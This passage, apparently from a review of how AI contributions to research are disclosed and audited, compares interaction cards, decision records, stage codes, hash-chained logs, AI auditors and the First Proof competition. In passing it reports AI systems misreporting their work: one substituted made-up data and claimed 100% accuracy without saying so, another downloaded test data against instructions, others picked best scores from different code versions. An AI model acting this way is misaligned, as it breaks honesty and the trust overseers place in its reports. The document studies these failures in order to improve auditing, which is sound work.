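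### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues proposed an interaction card, a short table in a paper that lists, in order, what the human asked and what the AI returned, with a link to the transcripts. They named it after model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their AI models.

The card for the eigenweights paper has three rounds. A person first asks for the eigenweights for groups of type A, one family in a standard classification of symmetry groups. Aletheia returns a fully correct solution, and the card lists the four mathematical techniques it used. In the next two rounds, the person asks the same question about type C and then type D, and Aletheia solves each by adapting those techniques. A link to the raw prompts and outputs appears below the rounds.

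The card is more informative than the grade A2. The techniques come from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians who first raised the problem, and the card lists no human hint that mentions them. A specialist can infer that the method was probably the AI's own idea and open the link to check. The card also shows that the second and third solutions were variations on the first, so the paper contains one new idea rather than three.

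In the card for the paper on independent sets, a person first asks for a proof of an inequality, and a Gemini model supplies it. A person then asks for a harder extension, and Aletheia returns an outline with several key ideas. Finally, the authors work out the details and devise new, simpler proofs. This order shows that the AI provided the strategy and people carried it out, which is the reverse of how mathematicians usually use AI. Even this brief card seems to contain an error, since it credits the first answer to Gemini 3 Deep Think, whereas the main text names Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

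Feng and colleagues treat the card as optional. As a minimum standard for results graded C or A, they suggest publishing at least the most important raw prompts and outputs, those that contain the essential new insights from the AI. This would take authors very little effort. It would also have shown whether the prompt behind Anthropic's enzyme finding told the agents to look for repeats, which was one of the main questions about that finding.

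The minimum standard has two gaps, however. Authors decide which outputs were essential, and they will naturally choose successful ones. For example, the eigenweights card leaves out the earlier failed tests. The standard also exempts results graded H, so a team that played down its AI's role and graded its paper H would not have to publish the prompts that could show the grade was wrong.

The card suits a project in which each request gets one answer and each answer leads to the next request. It fits long, untidy collaborations badly. Over several months, a mathematician might have three chats open at once, drop an idea on Monday and return to it on Thursday, and ask thirty small questions that together produce one lemma. To make a card, the author has to decide which messages form a round and who should get credit for an idea that both sides changed. Listing every message would reproduce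 the transcript, but reducing it to six rows means making the judgements about credit that the card was supposed to leave to readers.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the template may not suit other projects and describe their own interactions as "clean enough" for it, but the one behind their generalisation of problem 1051 may not have been. Its card shows three neat rounds. Aletheia solves the original problem. People prove a more general version and ask for a "meaningful, interesting generalization", and Gemini 3 Deep Think proposes one with a rough argument. People then extend it further, prove it and show that it cannot be improved. But when the team later tried to repeat the work with another agent, they found the interaction "too messy to replicate exactly". The card evidently simplifies what happened, and a reader cannot tell from it what the team left out.

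Some authors could not honestly fill in a card. Vincent Tan wrote two papers on a channel that two transmitters share, and disclosed that AI had helped to explore and test proof strategies, refine intermediate lemmas and look for gaps. Tian and Narayanan note that these disclosures don't identify any lemma as the AI's work. When human and AI contributions are this intertwined, they recommend that authors describe in general terms who did what and include any decisive steps they can still identify.

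A card also shows little when an agent works alone for a long time. For Claude's result on the zeta function, it would contain Jarred Sumner's request, a few messages of encouragement and the finished paper. All the failed ideas and the subagents' work would fit into one or two rows.

### Records of decisions

Trattner (2026), an information scientist at the University of Bergen, objects that journals ask researchers whether they used AI but not which choices it shaped, even though AI systems now help researchers decide what to study. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in *PLOS Biology* on December 3, Trattner proposes that researchers keep a decision record while they work. This short account would state which research choices AI shaped and who made the final choice.

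In *who did the thinking*, the UC OSPO Network, a group of open-source offices at the University of California, reviewed 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that had used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which of its suggestions the researchers had accepted, changed or rejected. The group's protocol, TRACE, has fields for who proposed an approach, whether anyone had asked for it, and what the researcher did with it.

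For the copper-zinc project that Fei and colleagues carried out with MatHarness, a decision record might have included the following entries.

| Choice | What the AI contributed | Who made the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which proposal to pursue | Wrote the proposals | A person |
| Whether to go on using a quick approximate model | Ran the more accurate calculations that contradicted it | A person |
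| Whether to discard comparisons with an energy shift above 0.5 electronvolts | Applied the rule | A person, who set it |
| Whether to widen the thesis to include the shape of the surface | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row shows why it matters to keep the record during the work. Fei and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of that change, and a dated note written that day, with the reason, would have resolved the conflict. Weeks later, the people involved may honestly remember the change differently.

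A decision record can still mislead readers about who was in control, because a person can make every final choice while the AI sets the options. In the first row, the person could only pursue a proposal that the AI had written. If researchers nearly always accept the first option on the list, the record will show many human decisions even though the researchers had very little influence. Rejected options are therefore worth recording too.

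Researchers also cannot record choices that they never noticed. A separate proposal with the same name, *TRACE* (2026), addresses this problem. In its example, an agent revises a manuscript in response to comments and, without being asked, drops a citation and swaps the order of two hypotheses. The record would list such choices beside the new version. The researcher would then accept, return or refuse the work, in their own words and under their own name.

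That would help, but someone or something has to pick out the choices that matter. MatHarness made thousands of tool calls, many of which involved a small decision. If the agent compiles the list, the researcher depends on its judgement of what was important. *TRACE* also lets researchers authorise an agent to accept work within stated limits while they remain accountable for the outcome. This saves time, but a single authorisation could cover hundreds of choices that nobody has looked at.

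### Codes for four stages

Tian and Narayanan classify the kind of process involved in each stage of research, rather than tracking individual decisions. They divide a project into four stages: formulating the problem, solving it, verifying the solution and explaining it to readers. A complete disclosure has five codes, one for each stage plus a second for verification, because checking an argument is different from checking a calculation.

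| Part of the work | Codes |
|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0: people supplied a specific problem. F-1: AI changed the direction of a broader human question. F-2: AI found the question, given only a general field |
| Solution | S-0: a prompt or brief exchange. S-1: a long exchange of ideas between people and AI. S-2: an agent or automated search working in a harness |
| Checking the reasoning | A-0: no complete check. A-1: authors or collaborators. A-2: an independent expert. A-3: a proof assistant such as Lean |
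| Checking the calculations | N-0: none needed. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: an independently repeated or formally verified certificate |
| Explanation | T-0: AI wrote the text. T-1: authors revised the AI's text. T-2: people wrote or substantially reorganised it |

The letter A has a different meaning in each of three schemes. It stands for almost entirely human work on the Agents4Science checklist, for essentially autonomous work on Google DeepMind's grid, and here for checking an argument. A3 on DeepMind's grid is an autonomous major advance, whereas A-3 here is a proof that a computer has checked, so anyone who quotes a code should name its scheme.

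Tian's own paper on data storage is a good example. It concerns codes that spread a file across several devices so that if one fails, the others can restore its data. The paper works out the trade-off between storage space and how much data is sent during a repair. Tian supplied the problem (F-0). GPT-6 Astra proposed the main line of argument and, after further prompting, produced a second argument, exact certificates for the calculations, a program to check them and a first draft (S-1). Tian verified the reasoning (A-1), tested the checking program (N-2) and revised the draft (T-1).

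Separate codes are most useful when one part of a paper is much stronger than another, because describing the whole paper as "verified" would hide the difference. Dimitris Papailiopoulos used AI agents to calculate the capacity of the binary deletion channel, a communication line that randomly loses some of the bits sent through it, to within a hundredth of a bit. The calculations have rigorous certificates (N-2), which show that the numbers are right but not that they imply anything about the channel. Agents developed the argument, reviewed it and wrote the manuscript, and Papailiopoulos acknowledged not fully understanding the proof. Tian and Narayanan therefore infer A-0 and treat the result as provisional.

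They applied the codes to 24 results in information theory, using the papers and other public material. They marked a code as an inference when the answer seemed clear from context but the authors had not stated it, and left it blank when they could not tell.

| Part of the work | Documented | Inferred | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Solution | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Checking the reasoning | 14 | 1 | 9 |
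| Checking the calculations | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Explanation | 7 | 11 | 6 |

The blanks reflect existing disclosures more than the codes, since the papers' authors could presumably have filled most of them in. The solution stage has the most blanks, although readers would look there to judge how independently the AI worked. Authors tend to document the problem and the calculations well but say little about how they worked with the AI. These patterns are tentative because Tian and Narayanan chose the cases as illustrations and used AI to help propose and refine the classifications.

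All 24 results are F-0, so the codes for AI-led formulation have not yet had a real test. Claude's result on the zeta function would probably count as F-1, because Sumner asked it to solve the Riemann hypothesis and it made progress on a related problem. Fujimura's agents chose their own questions, which suggests F-2. But F-2 allows only general guidance about the field, and a 7,300-word instruction document with a hint about societal problems may be more specific than that.

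Tian and Narayanan code parts of a paper separately when the distinction matters. Mahdavifar and Beirami's paper proves the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much a single bit can reveal about a noisy message, and also studies what happens with several bits. According to their disclosure, AI systems produced the one-bit proof under high-level human direction, while the authors directed the rest of the investigation themselves. The paper has two rows in the table because a single grade would have been wrong for at least one part.

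The codes' main weakness is that they describe the type of process but not how much people helped or in what way. S-1 applies whether an expert supplied the decisive idea in a long conversation or only pointed out mistakes. No code covers the number of failed attempts or how people selected the published result. A report that uses these codes would also need a selection ratio and a few sentences about the main human contributions.

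### The shorter disclosure in the Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks for much less. A working group of mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars published it in June after a conference at Leiden University, and individual mathematicians can sign it. Its first recommendation is that authors include a section headed "Tool and computational resource disclosure", which should cover language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software. The declaration leaves the section's form open, on the grounds that it will have to evolve, and refers authors to the guidelines of journals and professional organisations.

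In *On AI Disclosures*, the computer scientist William Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals should require detailed disclosures. In his own two-sentence disclosure, he reports using GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words from their definitions and help with the bibliography, and adds that all the writing is human. This short disclosure works well because it names the tool and the tasks, and readers need little more since the AI did nothing central.

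The same form can reveal almost nothing about a result that AI helped to prove. In a paper on the deletion channel, Soysal lists Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra as development tools. Tian and Narayanan could not tell from this which model did what, or how Soysal worked with them, and left the codes for solution and explanation blank. Yet readers would expect roughly such a list under the declaration's proposed heading. Trattner's decision record would have required Soysal to say which choices the models shaped, and the four-stage form would have required at least a description of how Soysal used them.

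*Disclosure is not documentation* proposes a short and a long form of statement, depending on how AI was used. A brief statement naming the tool and its purpose is often enough for spelling, grammar or light polishing. When AI affects the substance of the work, authors should document the task, the model, the type of prompt, what they did with the output and how they checked it. This rule is sensible, and it would require the long form from every paper that makes an autonomy claim.

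The Leiden section has one advantage over the other forms, which have no field for computing resources. A reader would judge a proof differently if it had taken one attempt with little compute rather than thousands of compute-intensive ones. A figure such as the 14 million output tokens in Anthropic's 3-SAT paper belongs in the Leiden section.

### What each form records and omits

| Form | Records | Omits |
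|---|---|---|
| Percentages by stage | The authors' estimate of the AI's share at each of four stages | What the percentage measures; checking and selection; what anyone actually did |
| Grid of autonomy and significance | An overall grade for who produced the core mathematics, and how important the result is | Individual contributions; failed attempts; the reasons for calling a contribution essential |
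| Interaction card | The main requests and answers in order, with a link to transcripts | Work before the first listed request; exchanges that the authors cut; most of what an agent does between messages |
| Decision record | Which choices AI shaped and who made the final choice | Choices that nobody noticed; how far the AI's suggestions limited the options |
| Four-stage codes | Where the question came from, how people and AI worked, who checked the result and who wrote it up | The amount and content of human help; the number of attempts; how people selected the result |
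| Leiden tool disclosure | The software and computing resources used | Who contributed which ideas or made which decisions, unless the authors volunteer it |

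## Can an outsider check the record?

The people who fill in these forms also make the autonomy claim. A reader who doubts the claim therefore has the same reason to doubt the interaction card or the row of codes beside it. Other kinds of evidence depend less on trust, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' word | Nothing directly, though authors risk their reputations if they lie | Any omission, exaggeration or lapse of memory |
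| Published transcripts | A summary that contradicts the transcripts | Edited or missing transcripts; help given elsewhere |
| A log fixed in time | Changes to the log after a known date | Interventions that nobody entered; entries that were false from the start |
| A successful rerun by others | The agent needing help that the rerun did not include | Help in the original run; an agent that looked up the published answer |
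| A run by an independent party | Hints from the developer during the run; failed runs that the developer leaves out | Human knowledge in the harness or the training data |

Transcripts and logs are evidence about what happened in the original project, while reruns and independent runs are evidence about what the agent can do. If an agent repeats a result without help, then help wasn't necessary, but someone may still have helped the first time. That possibility hardly matters for judging how capable the system is, but it matters a lot for deciding who deserves the credit.

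Authors' own accounts are weak evidence, even when detailed. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) print two tables of plausible results and ask the reader to pick the one from a real experiment, though both are invented. They add that someone who made up results can tick every box on a conference's checklist, and that the usual logging tools let authors choose which runs to share and edit the logs before sharing them.

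Transcripts are better because they contain details that a summary leaves out. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) is a public collection of 558 transcripts of agents doing scientific tasks. In a pilot analysis, three models had similar success rates, between 84% and 89%, but Claude Opus 4.6 made about 30 times as many errors along the way as GPT-5.4, a difference that could not be seen in the final answers.

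Few developers publish this much. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public material on 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*. Developers had released code for 20 systems, but execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) for only nine. In 21 of the 24, a person supplied something, such as a topic, a template or approval for each step. For at least half of the systems, then, people contributed to the work but outsiders cannot see a record of the runs.

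### How a hash-chained log works

A team can edit a transcript before publishing it. A hash-chained log makes later edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, always gives a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

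In a chain, the software computes each entry's code from the entry's text and the code before it. Keita and Homan write this as

ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁),

where eⱼ is entry number *j*, ℓⱼ is its code, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. Suppose a team logs three interventions in a search for new enzymes. The codes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Code before it | Its own code |
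|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 1, 09:00: person gives the agent its brief | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | June 1, 14:20: person tells it to look for repeats beside the gene | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | June 3, 10:05: person chooses candidate 7 for the laboratory | b093 | 4fa8 |

1. The software joins the first entry to a starting code, 0000, and computes 7c1e.
2. It joins the second entry to 7c1e and computes b093.
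3. It joins the third entry to b093 and computes 4fa8.
4. On June 3 the team publishes 4fa8 somewhere it cannot alter, such as a public register. The code reveals nothing about the log.
5. In September the team publishes the log. A reader repeats the three calculations and checks that the last one gives 4fa8.

Suppose that in August somebody changes the second entry to "person tells it to continue". Its code becomes, say, e51d. The third entry's code depends on the second's, so it changes too, perhaps to 92c6, which does not match the 4fa8 that the team published in June. Deleting or moving the second entry would also change the final code.

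The match shows that nobody changed an entry after June 3, but not that the team entered every intervention. If nobody had logged the instruction about repeats, the chain would have two entries instead of three and would pass the same check. The team could also have rewritten the whole log on June 2 and computed new codes. Publishing a code every evening would leave less time for such a rewrite.

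Tamper-evident records are much older than research agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, credits earlier work on hash-linked timestamps and tamper-evident audit logs. Encryption can also help establish when a record existed. In *First Proof* (2026), a test for AI systems, mathematicians posted ten unpublished research questions and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Google DeepMind's timestamped submission of Aletheia's answers served a similar purpose.

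It also matters who writes the log and who controls it. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe their company's research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK*. The application watches the agent and logs each action, along with a hash of every file the action read or changed. The agent has no tool for writing to this log, so it cannot simply record a flattering account of its own work. But the log is a file on the researcher's own computer, so it offers much less protection against a dishonest researcher, who could alter it and recompute any hashes that had not left the machine.

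Keita and Homan would therefore have an independent service sign the codes with a key that the authors never hold. Their software, K-Veritas, can also block an agent's action until the action is logged, which prevents gaps in the record of the actions it covers. Somebody must first list the actions to cover, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. The list can include everything the agent does through its harness, but not everything people do.

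### Help that leaves no entry

The simplest gap in the log is conversation outside the system. A researcher might read the agent's draft, discuss it with a colleague over lunch and come back with the missing idea. If the researcher then types "try the second approach again", the log will record that instruction but not the conversation behind it. The MatHarness project banned such help, but no log could show whether people had kept to the ban.

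Discarded runs are easier to deal with, at least in part. K-Veritas registers each run when it ends, including failed ones, and its report gives the number of runs and the number the authors kept. Keita and Homan acknowledge that this leaves out runs made without the software. A team could improve its brief over nine unrecorded attempts and switch on the recorder for the tenth. The log would accurately show one run and no interventions after the start. If the team had to register its plan and brief before its first attempt, it could make those unrecorded attempts only by breaking an explicit promise.

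Human knowledge can also enter through the harness or the model's training. A team can publish its prompts and harness, with a hash to show that they are the ones the run used. Training data are too large to inspect this way, and companies rarely release them. Nature reported that several models in the second round of First Proof solved one problem by adapting a human solution to a similar one. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the lack of citations in the models' answers "egregious". Even a perfect log of those runs might not show whose method the models had used, but a specialist who knew the literature could identify it.

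*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a system should not get much credit for autonomy if experts "invisibly repair its reasoning". This is fair, but readers can apply the rule only if they know about the repair.

An outsider can look for hidden help by examining timing. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where software prompts the agents at regular intervals. A person who tells an agent to post immediately disrupts that rhythm, so irregular timing suggests human involvement. The method would be much less useful for research agents, because a proof or a training job has no regular rhythm. It also could not detect a hint included in the original brief.

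### What auditors find in logs

Logs are more clearly useful for finding faulty methods. Luo and colleagues tested their AI auditor on four kinds of fault. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects by the two automated research systems, and half of the projects had the fault. The auditor, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model from May 2025, judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

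| Fault | Right, paper alone | Right, with logs and code | Faulty projects caught, with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of measure | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing what to report by its test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
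| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

Adding the logs and code helped most with leaking test data, where the code shows directly which data the system used.

In another experiment, they randomly reversed 20% of the answers in a test set, so a legitimate method should score at most about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers sometimes did not mention such changes.

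The false alarms would be a problem in practice. If 10 of every 100 submitted papers had one of these faults, then at the overall rates in the table the auditor would flag about 35 of the 100, and only about eight of those would be faulty. A journal could use these flags to decide which papers to examine more closely, but not to reject any.

We can learn little from the study about unreported human help. All four faults were things the research system had done, or appeared to have done, so the files contained evidence of them. Some faults were rare or absent in the real projects, and Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. To insert the test-data leak, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match. Anyone with the same access could remove evidence of a fault or a human hint from a log, and the study did not test whether the auditor would notice. If a person gave the hint by telephone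 and the agent then acted on a vague message, the log might contain no evidence of the hint.

Newer auditors do much better on faults that are in the record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from the final reports of each of three research systems and altered 25 of each 50 to make them false. They scored auditors by F1, which is 1 if an auditor flags every false claim and no true ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with the full records of the team's own system and 0.268 with only the report.

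The auditors did less well with the other two systems' records, even though these were also extensive. In one case, Queen and colleagues had deleted the report's warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across several experiments. So even when a team releases everything, outsiders may be unable to check much of it.

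Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and code, and only one of the 21 errors they reported was planted. The other four could also question an AI auditor with access to the full record, and 14 of the 33 errors they reported were planted. This is a large difference, though the groups were very small.

Even systems designed to be audited make claims that their records do not support. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, looked for unresolved mismatches between a system's claims and its sources, code or experiments. The rates for their own system ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, lower than the rates for the three systems they compared it with.

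### Running the work again

The finished code is the easiest thing to rerun. *ScientistOne* (2026) reran the code from papers by five research systems, including its own. For Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, the scores matched in only 5 of 12 papers. In four of the seven failures, the model that wrote the paper had picked the best score from a different version of the code. Rerunning code exposes such errors without any logs, but it doesn't show who thought of the method.

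Outsiders need to rerun the agent to test an autonomy claim, but chance makes the outcome hard to interpret. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each test of several programming agents ten times with identical settings. Results varied even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model choose the same words every time. Success rates on research problems can also be very low. If an agent succeeds in 7% of its attempts, roughly the rate for GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts at Erdős conjectures, a single rerun will fail 93% of the time, and twenty independent reruns will all fail about 23% of the time. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence against a claim, especially if the original team did not report how many attempts it had made.

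The model is often no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) rechecked the 15 models that a study had used in late May and early June. By August 17, the provider had withdrawn ten of them. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of models in biomedical papers, and 41.6% were of models with a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. In 2.9% of cases, the model was retired before the paper was published. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, but these models accounted for only 12.2% of mentions. Outsiders never had access to the internal models behind the 3-SAT and unit distance results.

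A third difficulty is that solutions soon appear online, where an agent with a search tool can find them, and a newer model may have learned them in training. Queen and colleagues discovered that their own agent had downloaded the test data for a protein task, against instructions. They found the round in which it happened, restored an earlier saved state and resumed with tighter restrictions on internet access. They also excluded a competing system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the answers online.

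Blocking a model's internet access stops it from searching for a solution, but not from recalling one it saw in training. The best safeguard against recall is to use a model trained before the solution appeared, but the company may have since withdrawn that model.

An independent party can avoid most of these problems by setting new questions. The questions in First Proof came from mathematicians' own research and had never been public. The Washington Post (2026) described the second round, in June, as part of a "mathematician-led effort" to test the technology. If the testers also run the model, they know what the prompt contained and how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom did much the same in their main test on Erdős conjectures.

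Independent testing still has two limits. First, testers usually reach a commercial model through the company's own servers, so they have to trust that nothing else, human or machine, contributes to the answers. They could rule this out by running the model on their own computers, but the company would have to give them the model's files. Second, an independent run cannot recreate the original discovery. If an agent solves five new problems without help, Anthropic's account of the 3-SAT work becomes more believable, but nobody will have checked what happened on October 16.

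### Confidentiality, cost and the labour of reading

Companies have good reasons not to publish full transcripts, which can contain unpublished ideas, patients' data or details of an unreleased model. Publishing excerpts partly solves this problem, and a hash chain makes the excerpts more credible. In Keita and Homan's version, each entry holds hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of the text. If a company published the text of ten entries out of a thousand, readers could confirm that those ten were genuine and see that it had withheld 990, but they could not tell whether the withheld entries contained hints.

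A trusted auditor could read the rest in private. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes that an agent's operator should sign a record of each important action and register it with an independent "Evidence Custodian". IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) proposes a common format for signed records of agents' conversations, which would let one auditor read several companies' records. Both are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and neither is an internet standard yet. Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, want disclosure statements in papers to link to agents' records and want independent bodies to oversee autonomous experiments.

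Readers would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the company cannot choose a lenient auditor. Keita and Homan take seriously the objection that a single signing service would have too much power over what counts as legitimate science, and that a thief who stole its key could forge records. They propose several independent services under a non-profit organisation.

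Keeping a log is fairly easy. A researcher using K-Veritas adds a few words in front of an existing command. Linking every claim to its evidence takes more work, so *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) suggests storing only identifiers and hashes for most files and keeping fuller records for selected claims. It also recommends distinguishing entries that software made during the run from those reconstructed afterwards.

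Reading the log is the most time-consuming part. The 3-SAT paper reports 14 million output tokens, or around 10 million words at three-quarters of a word per token. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 700 hours to read them, and much of the text would be difficult mathematics. AI auditors can do the first reading, but people still have to check what they flag. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, an auditor withdrew its report of a numerical error after a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

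Random checks would reduce the work further. Suppose a company deposits 40 transcripts with an auditor, and four of them contain hints that its papers don't mention. An auditor who reads five transcripts at random has about a 43% chance of reading at least one of the four, and reading ten raises this to 70%. For a company that depends on its reputation, even the lower figure may be a strong deterrent. The auditor should choose the transcripts only after the company can no longer change its logs, because otherwise the company could clean up the chosen ones.

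## Can claims from different organisations be compared?

Companies usually work on different problems under different rules, so an auditor who fully verified two companies' logs could still be unable to tell whose agent had worked more independently. The best early chance for a comparison came in February 2026, when several organisations tried First Proof's ten unpublished research problems.

Eleven mathematicians ran the project. They chose problems that had come up in their own research, and had a proof of roughly five pages or less for each. They published the problems on February 5 and scheduled the answers for release at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on February 13. Anyone could take part, using any AI system.

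*First Proof* set out to test whether AI could solve such problems "without an expert in the loop". A rule on the project's website required the AI to produce its proof autonomously, without relying on human input "for any mathematical idea or content" or for help in isolating the core of the problem. The last condition matters because telling an AI which difficulty to concentrate on can be a large hint, even if it contains no new mathematics.

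Nobody enforced the rule. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but did not require them. They set no limit on attempts, had no formal grading scheme, and said the problems were not yet a benchmark.

### The February entries

Google DeepMind reported the least human involvement. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) write in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted the problems unchanged into two versions of Aletheia, built on different Gemini models. They then used a second prompt, fixed in advance, to have Gemini 3 Deep Think check each answer and format it as a paper. This step rejected an answer to Problem 3 and revised two others. The team asked the model nothing afterwards, even about steps they did not understand, so their interaction card lists only the two prompts.

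Both versions produced candidate solutions to the same six problems and none for the other four. The team then named its preferred solution to each of the six, and most of the experts it consulted judged all six correct. The experts disagreed only about Problem 8, in symplectic geometry, where five of seven accepted the proof.

Google's internal rules kept the team from publishing before the official answers came out, so the team e-mailed its solutions to the organisers at 11:07 p.m. on February 13, 52 minutes before the deadline. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, later confirmed this publicly. The e-mail rules out copying from the official answers, but it doesn't show whether anyone gave the agent a hint. The e-mail also left out version A's solution to Problem 10 because the team had mislabelled a file.

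OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a much looser process. The company used an internal model that was still in training, and posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight, just after the deadline. It later withdrew its claim to have solved Problem 2, but thought at least five other proofs had "a high chance of being correct".

OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called the work a "fast sprint" and acknowledged that it was less clean than a controlled evaluation. The model could solve Problems 9 and 10 at the start of the week but solved 6 and 4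 only after more training, so the company's score combines results from several versions of the model.

Some commentators thought this broke the rules. Kolda, one of the organisers, published the essay *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* on a blog, and the blog's host wrote in an introduction that the human input was "strictly against the rules". The rule against help with the core of a problem seems to cover this input. OpenAI could reply that the strategies were the model's own, so its staff supplied no mathematical idea, but telling a model which of its ideas to pursue still means making a mathematical judgement for it.

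OpenAI's score is hard to correct for this help because the company does not specify in its account which problems received each kind of help, and the prompts in its appendix are examples meant to simulate the exchanges. Under a strict rule, the score could range from zero, if all five proofs depended on the suggestions, to five, if none did.

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, reported one solution, to Problem 6, which is about networks. According to gu-log's *A Coding AI Just Solved a University Math Problem* (2026), which retells a post by the company's founder, a coding agent ran by itself for four days and proved a stronger result than the official answer. The blog's account is from March 5, almost three weeks after the official answers came out. If the run also took place after their release, the agent could have found the official proof online and started from it,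 although it could not have simply copied the stronger result from that proof.

Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight of the problems between them, while members of the public managed three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives several possible reasons, including better unreleased models, better harnesses and undisclosed help from mathematicians. The February results are not enough to determine which of these explain the difference.

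### Clarifications and best attempts

Feng and colleagues found the rule unclear on two points. One was whether a result still counts as autonomous if a reviewer asks for clarification. Suppose an AI writes a proof, a reviewer asks about a technical step, and the AI's reply makes the argument rigorous. They thought the result could still count as autonomous if the team published the whole exchange and observers agreed that the reviewer had supplied no mathematics. Referees routinely ask human authors such questions. But finding the weak step in a proof at this level takes expertise, so the exchange still requires an expert.

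Two of the seven experts did not accept the agent's solution to Problem 8. They had found no error, but thought it lacked detail, especially at a step that extends a smoothing from the corners of a surface along its edges. If someone had asked the agent to expand that step, as OpenAI's staff did with some proofs, all seven might have accepted the result. The request would have contained no mathematical idea, but it would have pointed the agent to the weakest part of its proof. It is probably fairest to record such a request as help and grade the proof both before and after it.

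It was also unclear whether experts may pick the best of several attempts. Feng and colleagues read the rules as allowing this, but thought it could give a huge advantage unrelated to the AI's ability, since extra attempts raise the chance of success. They acknowledge that they drew on their own expertise when they named their preferred solutions.

The experts' choice between the versions affected three problems. Both versions solved Problems 2, 9 and 10, but only version A solved Problem 5, and only version B solved Problems 7 and 8. Choosing by coin toss would have given 4.5 correct solutions on average, compared with the experts' six.

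The choice was difficult on Problem 7. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the fatal error in version A's proof as highly concealed. Before testing whether an AI checker could find it, the researchers cut the proof down to its first argument and spelled out an assumption that specialists take for granted.

Aletheia's score therefore depends on the counting rule, even though the outputs are the same.

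| Counting rule | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Better of the two versions, by majority of experts | 6 |
| Better of the two versions, only if the experts were unanimous | 5 |
| Version B alone, by majority | 5 |
| Version B alone, only if unanimous | 4 |
| Version A alone | 4 |
| Version A alone, only solutions e-mailed before the deadline | 3 |

Version A used the newer Gemini model, so a reader who saw only the single-version scores might conclude that Google's models had got worse. Each version was run once on ten problems, so a difference of one is more likely to be luck.

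OpenAI's score of five could be lower than, equal to or higher than Google's, depending on the row. The top row seems the closest match because both companies selected among attempts, but only OpenAI also suggested strategies and asked for clarifications. The companies also had their proofs judged differently. Google consulted at least two academic mathematicians on each problem, some of them partly affiliated with the company, and counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. OpenAI relied on expert feedback and public discussion, and gave no comparable standard. Google's lead of one problem also depends on a split vote, so the February results do not support a ranking.

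The way wrong answers are scored could also change the gap. Google left four problems blank, whereas OpenAI posted an attempt at every problem. If each wrong proof had lost a point, Google's preferred solutions would still have scored six, but OpenAI would have scored zero if its other five proofs were all wrong.

### How the later rounds tightened the rules

The organisers also sometimes found it hard to tell what the AI had done alone and what it had done with guidance from mathematicians, according to an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In February, Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, had asked in Scientific American how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI" once people were involved.

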